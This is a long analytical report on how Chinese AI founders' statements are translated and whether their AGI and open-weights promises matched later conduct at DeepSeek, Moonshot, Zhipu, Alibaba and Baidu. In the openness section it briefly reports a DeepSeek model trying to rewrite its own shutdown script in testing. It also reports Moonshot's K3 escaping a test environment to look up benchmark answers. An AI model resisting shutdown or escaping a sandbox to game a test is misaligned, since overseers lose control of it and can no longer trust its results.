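The word 开源 (open source) is hard to translate too, because people disagree about what it covers in AI. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, acknowledges wide disagreement over the definition. Some translators prefer "open weights", which may describe the release more accurately but can narrow what the speaker meant.

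Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted others to be able to reproduce its work and would tell them how if they failed. He called this part of 开源. Translating the term as "open weights" would leave out that offer, while "open source" might suggest that DeepSeek publishes everything it used. It is safer to translate it as "open source" and list separately what the company released.

Even a good translation can change the emphasis. Liang told Waves in 2024 that 给予其实是一种额外的荣誉, "giving is actually an additional honour". In ChinaTalk's translation, contributing to open source "earns us respect". The Chinese presents giving as an honour in itself, while the English puts more weight on what DeepSeek gets in return. Liang went on to say that such behaviour makes a company attractive, so the translation slightly strengthens a self-interest that he did express.

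At the beginning of that interview, Waves told Liang that some people called DeepSeek the industry's 鲶鱼 (catfish) because its low prices had set off a price war. Liang replied that DeepSeek had become one by accident. ChinaTalk translated the word literally and added a note that it was probably a reference to a television drama in which catfish stand for market disruptors. A more likely source is the "catfish effect", a common business expression in China that comes from a story about fishermen who put a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep the sardines moving.

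Liang's "catfish" has also appeared in English as "disruptor", which is shorter than an explanation of the metaphor. But "disruptor" suggests a company that sets out to overthrow its rivals, whereas the catfish in the metaphor makes the other fish swim faster. A reader looking for signs of aggression could find one in a word Liang did not use, even though he denied in the same answer that he had meant to start anything.

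### Quotations that have no original

Paraphrase can change a founder's words before anyone translates them. Asked in 2024 why DeepSeek had surprised Silicon Valley, Liang said Americans were not used to a Chinese company joining their 游戏 (game) as an innovative contributor. Seven months later, the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) paraphrased his answer, changing "game" to 竞争 (competition) and "innovative contributor" to "innovator".

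The magazine put no quotation marks around the passage but kept "we", so the rewording reads like speech. An English translator could easily add the quotation marks, which would attribute to Liang a sentence about competing with America that he never said. A policy researcher might then take it as evidence of how hard China is racing. The original is about contributing, a theme Liang also raised elsewhere in the interview.

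The same article includes a question for Liang that DeepSeek's own chatbot wrote after someone asked it to act as a reporter. The question accuses DeepSeek of exploiting cheap chips that High-Flyer had stockpiled, instead of making a real technical advance. Xinmin Weekly explains where the question came from, but if a repost dropped that explanation, readers would assume that a journalist had asked it. The chatbot could just as easily have written an answer for Liang, which readers could then mistake for his own words.

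Invented quotations are harder to detect than bad translations because there is no original to compare them with. According to the Reuters story carried by Fidelity, Liang had given only two press interviews before late January 2025, both to Waves, so a quotation attributed to a press interview from that period should match one of them. A quotation that matches neither is suspect but not proven to be forged, since Liang had also spoken at events. Nover's article includes a photograph of him giving a speech at a private-equity awards ceremony in Shanghai in 2019.

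Quotations attributed to Liang from his meetings with Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025 call for even more caution. The official accounts quote nothing he said, so a genuine quotation from either meeting would have to come from someone who was there. The meetings would also have been a convenient setting for invented patriotic remarks, because his attendance was widely known.

Warnings about a source can also disappear as a quotation spreads. The Gelonghui copy of the investor transcript begins with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Fan and Li call the remarks "widely attributed" to him. A later article with only "Liang said" leaves out information that readers need.

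### How to check a quotation without knowing Chinese

A reader with a browser and a machine translator can catch most of these mistakes in a few minutes.

1. Find the date, the occasion and the question. If an article gives none of these, treat the words as somebody's summary, however many quotation marks surround them. The slogan about financing fails this test.

2. Find the passage in Chinese. Terms such as AGI, API and Llama often stay in Latin letters, so searching the Chinese page for them leads to the right paragraph. Bilingual versions such as Sinocism's make this step unnecessary.

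3. Look for the small words. 短期内 means "in the short term", 目前 "at present" and 可能 "possibly" or "probably", while 不 and 没有 usually mark a negative. If an English sentence contains a "not" and the Chinese has neither negative, something has probably gone wrong. Some common words contain 不 without being negative, so ask the machine translator for a literal version of the whole sentence.

4. Recalculate the numbers. A figure in 亿 divided by ten gives billions, so 500亿 is 50 billion. Then compare the result with other figures in the same text, such as the company's valuation.

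5. Compare a second English version, preferably one that somebody made separately from the Chinese. The Standard's report would have exposed the false "decision not to open source". Two articles that copied the same translation count as one.

6. Read what the speaker says before and after. This is the best protection against transcription errors, because a machine translator will faithfully translate the wrong word. If a founder who calls AGI his goal for four hours suddenly calls it poor value for money, suspect the transcript before concluding that he has changed his mind.

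## Whether stated AGI ambitions predicted later conduct

An analyst with a reliable quotation can compare it with what the company did next. A fair comparison needs a dated statement, the conduct it implies, the conduct that followed, and a judgement about whether a company with no interest in AGI would have done the same.

Training large general models is weak evidence that a company is aiming for AGI. Robin Li of Baidu told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, yet Baidu kept training such models and released Ernie 5.0 in November 2025.

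### Liang Wenfeng's choices

In July 2024 Liang told Waves that research and technological innovation would "always be our top priority", in ChinaTalk's translation. If he meant it, we would expect DeepSeek to have kept producing general models with new designs and put little effort into consumer products.

DeepSeek's later releases fit Liang's stated ambitions. The company followed V2 with V3 in December 2024, R1 a month later and V4 in 2026. Its smaller projects matched the bets Liang had named. It built a theorem-proving model for mathematics and, for multimodality, Janus-Pro, which can interpret and generate images. V4 continued the kind of work DeepSeek had done in V2. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an English newsletter article, describes V4 as a redesign of the attention mechanism and training recipe that reduces the computation needed to process million-token texts.

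But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so a company that only wanted revenue would have improved them too. Its neglect of its own app is better evidence. The app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, and most companies would have hurried to add features and subscriptions. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little work into maintaining them, but kept them because their users were so loyal. Liang was describing his own discipline to people he wanted to impress, but a company that wanted consumer revenue would have lost money by neglecting its app.

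DeepSeek's reported use of its chips also supports him. The company keeps most of its computing power for training new models, which means giving up some sales to paying customers, whom it charges extra at busy times.

Liang's description of his staff also holds up. He had said that the V2 team was entirely local and mostly young. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. This is better evidence of how DeepSeek hires than of its ambitions, since local graduates also cost less than prominent researchers returning from abroad. Liang also claimed that assigned tasks take up no more than half of employees' time, leaving the rest for their own research. That would be stronger evidence that DeepSeek is a research laboratory, but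 only employees can confirm it.

Liang ruled out video generation in May 2026, and DeepSeek had not released a video generator by December. Seven months is a short test, and DeepSeek hadn't released one before May either, so he was partly describing a choice he had already made. Still, other Chinese companies earn money from video, and Liang gave it up for a reason connected with AGI. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence.

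Coding agents are the hardest of Liang's choices to interpret, because a company aiming for AGI and a company aiming for software revenue would both build them in 2026. They are products, which he said in 2024 he would mostly leave to others, but they also help DeepSeek's researchers build the next model.

Over two and a half years, DeepSeek behaved much as Liang had said it would. In at least two respects, the app and the chips, it acted differently from a company that put products first.

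### Yang Zhilin's forecast

Yang made a more precise, checkable claim in an interview that Overseas Unicorn published on 21 February 2024. He said he was "quite confident" that Moonshot could produce a model on the scale of 10²⁶ FLOPs within a year, in ChinaTalk's translation. FLOPs here are the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. Yang put the best models of the time between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

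The forecast fell due in February 2025. The best model to check it against is Kimi K2, which Moonshot released that July, because its technical report gives the necessary numbers. A standard approximation for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about twice that work again to calculate how each parameter should change. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for any one token, so only the active parameters count. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

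6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

This is about one thirty-third of the computing Yang forecast, and K2 came five months after his deadline. It is also below the range he had given for the best models of early 2024. Moonshot's earlier models could have used more, but it would be strange for a company to replace a flagship model with one trained on a thirtieth of the computing. The approximation leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed the main training run (practice on tasks, with rewards for success), but closing the gap would have required more than thirty times the main run's computing.

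An analyst who used K2's total parameter count, 1.04 trillion, would wrongly conclude that K2 matched Yang's prediction. The formula would give 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly what he predicted. He can't have meant total parameters, because he explained in the same interview that a mixture of experts lets a company use more parameters without more operations.

The training compute of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is harder to estimate. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active parameters. But Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens, the number of chips or the hours they ran, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on K3's training. The table shows how much compute different token counts would imply.

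| Tokens assumed for K3 | Operations | Shortfall against 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (same as K2) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 times |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | None |

The last row would require ten times as much data as K2 used, which is very unlikely because Moonshot complains about the shortage of good text. The probable number of chips also points to the middle of the table. 华尔街见闻 infers that Moonshot has at least several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation. If it used 5,000 of them for ninety days, and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of its rated speed), they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

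The best estimate for K3 is therefore about 2 × 10²⁵, though it could easily be off by a factor of two. Yang's forecast had probably still not come true seventeen months after its target date. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion total parameters, according to *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026). The parameter count alone isn't enough to tell whether that model reached the level he forecast.

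### Was the intention false too?

Yang's forecast may have failed because he never meant to carry it out, because he couldn't, or because he found a better way.

He made the forecast while raising more than $1 billion, so it was never strong evidence of intent.

Money does not seem to have been the obstacle. On the same assumption about chip speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, which Moonshot could have paid from its new funds. But finishing in ninety days would have required about 32,000 Hopper chips working together. Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China in October 2023.

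Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, saying the company knew it "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and therefore concentrated on fundamental research and efficiency. This explanation is plausible, but it only partly excuses Yang, who misjudged a problem he already knew about. The restriction was four months old when he gave his forecast, and in the same month he told Tencent News that chips would probably not be a major bottleneck for a year or two.

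Moonshot's efficiency gains partly made up for the shortfall in operations. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's. If K3 used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, matching it with K2's methods would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵. Muon, the optimizer that K2 already used, had roughly doubled what a model learned from each token. Counting both gains, which is generous, K3 may be about as good as a 10²⁶-operation model built with the methods of early 2024. Yang's forecast was still wrong, because it was about operations rather than quality, but this estimate suggests that he got much of what he wanted the operations for.

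Moonshot's later conduct is the best evidence that its founder meant to build larger models. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, and more than twice as many as the 49 billion of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes Moonshot's argument for this choice. Open-model developers had improved what happens after the main training run but had mostly stopped scaling at about a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if they kept refining models of similar size, they would converge with one another while the best closed models pulled further ahead.

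A large model also costs more to serve. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3's launch because a rush of users strained its computing capacity. A company that cared mainly about subscriptions would have had reason to choose a smaller model, though Moonshot may simply have underestimated demand.

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's different approaches also make it harder to measure ambition by model size. Moonshot put more computation into each token, while DeepSeek tried to use less and now hopes for a breakthrough in continual learning. Both approaches are reasonable for a company that wants AGI, so an analyst who ranked the two companies by active parameters would learn more about their theories of how to reach it than about their sincerity.

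Yang's technical plans have proved much more reliable than his forecast. DIGITIMES traces K3 to work he presented at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, including Attention Residuals, which K3 uses. In a Reddit session in November 2025, the Moonshot team led users to expect that K3 would use Kimi Delta Attention, and it does. zhangxinyue (2025) reports from the same session that a million-token context window would probably return in a later release, and K3 has one.

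These statements were easier to get right because Moonshot must already have chosen much of K3's design by March, so Yang was describing decisions more than predicting them. Such talks are useful for predicting what a company will release in the next few months, but much less useful for judging where it will be in three years.

### Two milestones and "some degree of AGI"

Yang also made three longer forecasts in his February 2024 interview with Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News. He said two milestones would take two to three years, possibly less. The first was a unified model of the world that handled every kind of data in one general, scalable architecture, and the second was AI that could keep improving without new data from people. He also expected "some degree of AGI" within three years. The forecast periods therefore all end by the end of February 2027.

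Moonshot has made progress towards the first milestone, though it started late. In November 2025, its flagship K2 Thinking still handled only text. According to zhangxinyue, the team told Reddit users that this was deliberate, because models that handle images and video need far more data preparation and computing. K2.5 followed two months later. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compared introducing images early and late in training, and found that mixing in a smaller proportion from early on worked better for the same total amount of data. Introducing images early was a step towards a unified design, because developers usually added vision to a finished language model.

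By December 2026, Moonshot had made partial progress toward Yang's stated ambitions. According to the company's announcement, K3 can work with text, images and video. But it still uses a separate vision encoder, which turns pictures into a form the main model can read, and it relied on an outside tool to create the horse and rider in a demonstration game. It also still has a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. Yang told Overseas Unicorn in 2024 that the tokenizer was a core problem for that year and that models might eventually do without one.

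The second milestone is further off. Yang compared AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation had to unplug the data cable. Moonshot has found ways to get more out of the data it has. For K2, the team compared training on the same text ten times with training on ten rewritten versions once each. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8% with repetition and 28.9% with rewriting. Moonshot also trained K2 partly by having it judge its own answers. But K2 still depended on original text that someone had to write.

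Near the end of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the small programs that run calculations on chips. AI was helping to improve the next AI, which is close to the spirit of Yang's forecast but isn't what he described, because faster training software doesn't remove the need for human data. Moonshot would have to make a large advance by the end of February to meet the milestone as he stated it.

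Yang's forecast of "some degree of AGI" was almost impossible to get wrong. He explained that AI would be able to do many of the things people did at the time, perhaps better than they could. By that standard, the forecast has already come true. In one of Moonshot's own examples, K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that would normally take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. But Yang was predicting what AI in general would be able to do, so his forecast would have come true even if Moonshot had abandoned the field in 2025.

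### Zhang Peng and Zhipu's accounts

Zhang said in 2026 that Zhipu had been aiming for AGI since 2019 and that its commercial activity depended on keeping its models ahead. This implies that Zhipu would spend heavily on research, even when customers want something simpler.

Zhipu's listing prospectus allows a comparison between the company's stated AGI ambitions and its later conduct. In 2024 Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, about seven times its revenue of about 312 million yuan. In the first half of 2025 it spent more than eight times its revenue. Yet around 85% of its revenue in that half-year came from installing models on customers' own systems, which is closer to contract work than to selling a standard product.

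Zhipu earned most of its money from contracts but spent many times that amount on research. It would hardly have accepted such losses if contracts had been its real purpose and AGI only a slogan, because it could have installed somebody else's open model for much less.

The spending is weaker evidence that Zhipu wants AGI in particular. MiniMax, which was better known for companion and video apps, spent about six times its revenue on research in 2024. Any start-up trying to keep up with the best models had to do something similar, whether its founder wanted AGI or a successful listing. Zhang told Xueqiu that Zhipu would take whatever form the market needed, and Zhipu's accounts are consistent with that too.

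How Zhipu divided its research spending would be more informative than the total, because original research takes many more experiments than copying a known model. Epoch AI, a research institute, separates the cost of final training runs from other spending by comparing Zhipu's reported spending on computing between mid-2024 and mid-2025 with the estimated cost of those runs for models released from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The release dates are later because companies pay for most of the research several months before a model comes out. The remainder went to experiments, failed attempts and smaller models. A large remainder would suggest original research, but it could also come from inefficiency.

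Tang Jie's account of giving up two established research fields is still better evidence of Zhipu's early ambition than any of these ratios. The company's financial statements mainly show that it kept spending on models after finding customers who would pay for installations.

### The founders who retreated

Liang, Yang and Zhang are famous partly because their companies are still building frontier models. Studying only them would make talk of AGI look like a better predictor of later conduct than it was.

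Kai-Fu Lee started 01.AI in 2023 to build its own general models, and he too spoke of AGI as the goal. In January 2025 he confirmed that the company would stop training very large models. Much of the team that had trained them moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and within months 01.AI was selling business software based on DeepSeek's models.

Wang Xiaochuan launched Baichuan in April 2023, saying he wanted to build a Chinese OpenAI. Two years later he told employees that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medicine. He kept using the word AGI, because he had argued that building an AI doctor was a way to reach it. An analyst who tracked his vocabulary would have seen little change while the company was withdrawing from competition in general-purpose AI.

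In 2024 Waves counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, including DeepSeek. At least two of the seven had retreated within a year. If all seven founders said they wanted to build AGI, or something close to it, an analyst could not have told from those statements alone which of them would continue. Liang expected only two or three of the other six to survive, and he gave business reasons, such as whether a company had a clear idea of its position.

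Lee and Wang's retreats don't prove that they were insincere. Training costs were rising, and DeepSeek was giving away models better than theirs. A founder who wants AGI may still decide that his company can't afford to pursue it. Liang, by contrast, had a hedge fund to pay for the research, and Yang raised more than $1 billion in one round. Access to money and chips may have been a better predictor of who would persist than anything the founders said about their goals.

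### Eddie Wu and Alibaba's data centres

Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who has more money than any of the start-up founders, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's main goal in AI. Days later, the company announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, Wu called AGI a certainty and said the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people.

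Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan in the four quarters to September 2025, close to the 127 billion a year that its announced plan required, and Wu said the original figure might be too small. Alibaba also kept building very large models. 华尔街见闻 reports that the company previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's launch.

This record is much stronger evidence of a spending plan than of an ambition to build superintelligence. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business and can rent its data centres to anyone who needs computing power. A chief executive who expected AI to remain a useful office tool could have had good reason to make a similar investment, and talking about AGI would have helped justify it to shareholders.

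Lin Junyang's remark at AGI-Next about delivery commitments counts somewhat against Wu's stated ambition. If customers were using most of the computing available to the Qwen team in January 2026, Alibaba was not yet giving AGI research priority in the use of its chips, however much it was spending on new ones. The share of new capacity that goes to Qwen's researchers would be a fairer test of Wu's ambition than the total amount of new capacity.

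### Is China racing to AGI?

These individual records bear on a larger dispute over the claim that China is racing to AGI. That can mean that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, that they want to build it before the Americans do, or that the Chinese state is directing money and chips toward building it. Writers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) typifies the race framing, reporting that China "appears to be rapidly erasing America's lead in advanced AI" and that Moonshot's K3 alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington. The quoted claim is about ability, and Moonshot itself acknowledged that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if K3 had caught up completely, that would not show that Moonshot was pursuing AGI, because a company that only wanted to sell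 coding tools would have tried to catch up too.

The case for a race is stronger when it starts from what the companies do. DeepSeek keeps most of its chips for training, and Moonshot justified building K3 by arguing that open models would otherwise fall further behind closed ones. Wu has named superintelligence as his goal and is spending tens of billions of dollars. These companies are not acting as if they would be content to apply American inventions a year later. The state is also involved. A national AI fund has invested in DeepSeek, and the premier has invited one founder after another.

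*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a state programme in Wuhan that puts "embodied" AI into industry, commerce and government. The paper argues that such systems will become more intelligent as they learn from the real world, and so offer a path to AGI that doesn't depend on ever larger language models. If this is right, chip purchases alone would understate China's effort to reach AGI. But the argument also makes it hard to find evidence against a race to AGI, because a government that only wanted better factories would put AI into them too.

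In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by contrast, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) finds little evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence, and he warns that Americans who believe it is may help to start such a race.

Chinese policy gives this view considerable support. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, which call for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and stressed practical applications and self-reliance. Supporters of the race view can cite a Politburo meeting in April 2023 that called for attention to 通用人工智能. But this term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and five months after ChatGPT's release the officials may well have meant chatbots.

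The allocation of chips is harder to explain away. Huawei reportedly sold larger internet companies more of its chips than it allocated to DeepSeek. If Beijing were trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, it would probably have made sure that the laboratory most devoted to that goal got chips first. In 2025 Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have. This slowed Chinese laboratories in the short run but helped Chinese chipmakers, which makes sense if the government values independence more than reaching AGI a year sooner. It could also make sense if the government is preparing for a very long competition.

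The companies differ in how much they want to win. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not competition. In ChinaTalk's account of the 2026 investor meeting, Liang speaks of a "historic mission" to overcome China's dependence on foreign hardware, but he doesn't sound hurried. ChinaTalk adds that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over, so Liang's calm may partly reflect DeepSeek's position behind the leaders. Moonshot compares itself more openly with the leading American companies.

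On present evidence, DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to build AGI. Alibaba and Zhipu probably are too, though they also run businesses that would justify much of the same spending. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI is much weaker. The state's published plans and handling of chips fit a policy of spreading AI through the economy and relying less on foreign suppliers.

Beijing's role could change faster than the companies' goals, because it already has ways to influence them and Anthropic's Mythos alarmed some officials. A change in who gets scarce chips would be better evidence of such a shift than another founder's speech. If Huawei began to supply DeepSeek and Moonshot before its largest commercial customers, or if regulators let only those two labs buy foreign chips, the case for a state-led race would be considerably stronger.

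## Whether commitments to openness predicted later conduct

Openness is easier to check than ambition because anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, when, and under what licence.

An analyst still has to decide what counts as open, because almost every large developer publishes something. OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight models, as Scientific American points out, but keep their most capable systems closed. The useful test is whether a company publishes the best general model it sells, within a few months of launching it.

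The table compares what leaders said with what their companies later released, up to early December 2026. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the work.

| Company | Statement | Later conduct | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | July 2024: Liang says it will not go closed | Published its main models from R1 (January 2025) to V4.1-Flash (autumn 2026); set conditions for its strongest weights in December 2026 | Mainly MIT |
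| Moonshot | February 2024: Yang says a company with a leading model would probably be unreasonable to release it | Kept its main Kimi models closed until July 2025, then published K2, K2.5 and K3 | Modified MIT for K2 and K2.5; Moonshot's own for K3 |
| Moonshot | July and October 2026: the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro will follow by a set date | Published both on time | Moonshot's own for K3 |
| Baidu | April 2024: Robin Li says open models will fall further behind | Opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025; launched Ernie 5.0 that November without weights | Apache 2.0 for Ernie 4.5 |
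| Alibaba | September 2025: Eddie Wu says it has firmly chosen open source | Published Qwen 3.5 and a small Qwen4 model in 2026; launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without weights | Apache 2.0 for most open Qwen models |
| Zhipu | July 2025: Zhang Peng defends open release but promises nothing | Published GLM-4.6 (September 2025) and GLM-5 (February 2026) | MIT |

### DeepSeek's promise and its new conditions

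Liang has kept his promise so far. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as a fully open model, and its news page lists eleven more model releases by October 2026. ChinaTalk wrote in August that DeepSeek had released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence. V4.1-Flash followed in September, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a newsletter's survey of open models, includes the model's October update.

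DeepSeek also loosened its licence terms after Liang made the promise. It published V3's weights in December 2024 under a licence that banned some uses, including military ones, but released R1 a few weeks later with no such limits.

DeepSeek's only real delay in releasing weights lasted two months. It previewed its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, without weights in November 2024 and published R1 in January 2025. Someone who checked in December 2024 could have concluded that Liang had broken his word, so a fair test has to allow a few months.

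However, the promise may not have helped analysts much in predicting what the company would do. DeepSeek was already publishing its models before July 2024, so anyone who ignored the interview and assumed it would keep doing so would also have been right.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest English account. The company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will put the model in one of three tiers for each area.

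| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Its standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of red lines (dangers it will not accept), measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
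| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented proof of a safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the safety filters that run on its own servers, because people who download a model do not get those filters. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% of tests with them.

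The policy makes Liang's unconditional promise conditional. It does not break the promise, since it reaffirms DeepSeek's commitment to open weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek would not release a weaker model while running a better one itself. The company now approves online service and open weights separately, so it could run a better model than the one it releases.

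Most of DeepSeek's future flagships will probably fall into L2 or above, because the strongest open model in an area may well be DeepSeek's own, and a company seldom launches a flagship weaker than its last. Committee approval will therefore be routine. L3 would matter only if DeepSeek caught up with the best closed models in some area, so its policy is most permissive while it is behind them.

The policy also makes a future refusal to publish a model's weights harder to interpret. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts joining when necessary. DeepSeek has promised to explain in each model's documentation why it published the weights, but it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. If it withheld the weights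 of an L3 model, outsiders could not easily tell whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons.

### Moonshot's dated promises and its licences

Yang had not promised openness before Moonshot openly released K2 in July 2025. Until then, the company had opened only small research models. An analyst who took his 2024 remarks as a statement of policy would have expected Kimi to stay closed, but the release was less surprising given the exception he had made for companies that had fallen behind.

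Moonshot has since made promises with deadlines. It launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the day it had set. It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* said the weights would follow by 4 November. Three days after the launch, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that "open-weight" described an intention until Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot did so on the day of the deadline, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

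These promises were easy to keep because the models were finished, and anyone would have noticed within two weeks if Moonshot had broken them. They are good evidence about a particular release but poor evidence about the next one. The delay also gave Moonshot eleven or twelve days when nobody else could sell access to its newest model.

Moonshot's licences became stricter as it published more capable models. K2 came with the MIT licence and an extra condition that companies prominently display the name "Kimi K2" on any product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Maffulli (2025) raised this condition on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, using a term for software that has to show its maker's name.

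The K3 licence also uses a $20 million figure, but it is far more restrictive. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the clause, which covers any "Model as a Service" company (one that sells access to models on its own servers) whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

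K2's condition began at $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, in revenue from the product that used the model. K3's begins at $20 million a year and is based on the company's total revenue. A cloud company with $25 million in annual revenue would need Moonshot's agreement even if only $100,000 of it came from hosting models. A bank with a thousand times that revenue could run K3 on its own machines without Moonshot's agreement, provided that it did not sell access to models.

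Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause does not apply to small companies, researchers or most ordinary businesses.

On the day K3 was released, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Willison found that most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Companies that host open models usually compete on price. Moonshot's agreements may have discouraged them from undercutting it, or K3 may simply be too expensive to run for less.

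Moonshot has kept to the "open-source strategy" Yang described in the 2025 Reddit session if 开源 ("open source") means that anyone can download the weights. K3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition, under which a licence may not restrict who uses the software or for what kind of business. Willison credits the company for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

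### The dangerous model that Moonshot did not close

In the same Reddit session, when asked about closing a larger model, the team half-joked that it might do so if the model became too dangerous. Within a year, Moonshot had a model that could meet that condition.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 had drawn attention in August by escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of its successor, K3.1 Pro, with no precautions solved 90.5%.

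Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and then published the model. The released version failed 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% failure rate of the version without precautions. It still solved 81%, more than twice as many as K3.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and its figures closely fit that aim. It reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, just above the released version of K3.1 Pro but below the unmodified one.

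This is better evidence of concern about misuse than a speech would be, because Moonshot gave up some ability that it could have advertised. But the sacrifice was small, since few customers choose a model for its skill at breaking into software, and Moonshot reported strong results in ordinary programming.

Government pressure is another possible motive. In the week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The proposal can hardly have caused the change by itself, since Moonshot must have chosen its training material earlier, but the company may have known what officials were planning. Moonshot also had reason to reassure Washington, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

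The joke was a fairly poor guide to what Moonshot did. It correctly implied that danger could affect a release, but anyone who took it as a plan would have expected a closed model, whereas Moonshot published a weakened model.

DeepSeek's policy and Moonshot's aim share a weakness. Both companies compare a new model with the strongest open model already available, so each release by one can make the other's next release look more acceptable. Their small steps could add up to a large change without either company taking a large step alone. DeepSeek's red lines are meant to set a fixed limit, but the company applies them using expert judgement and has not published numerical thresholds.

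### Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu

Robin Li made the most forceful case against openness, and his company reversed its position fastest. In April 2024 he argued that open models would keep falling further behind. He said a closed model earns money, which pays for computing power and skilled people. He also thought Baidu could derive small models from its best closed one that would beat open models of the same size.

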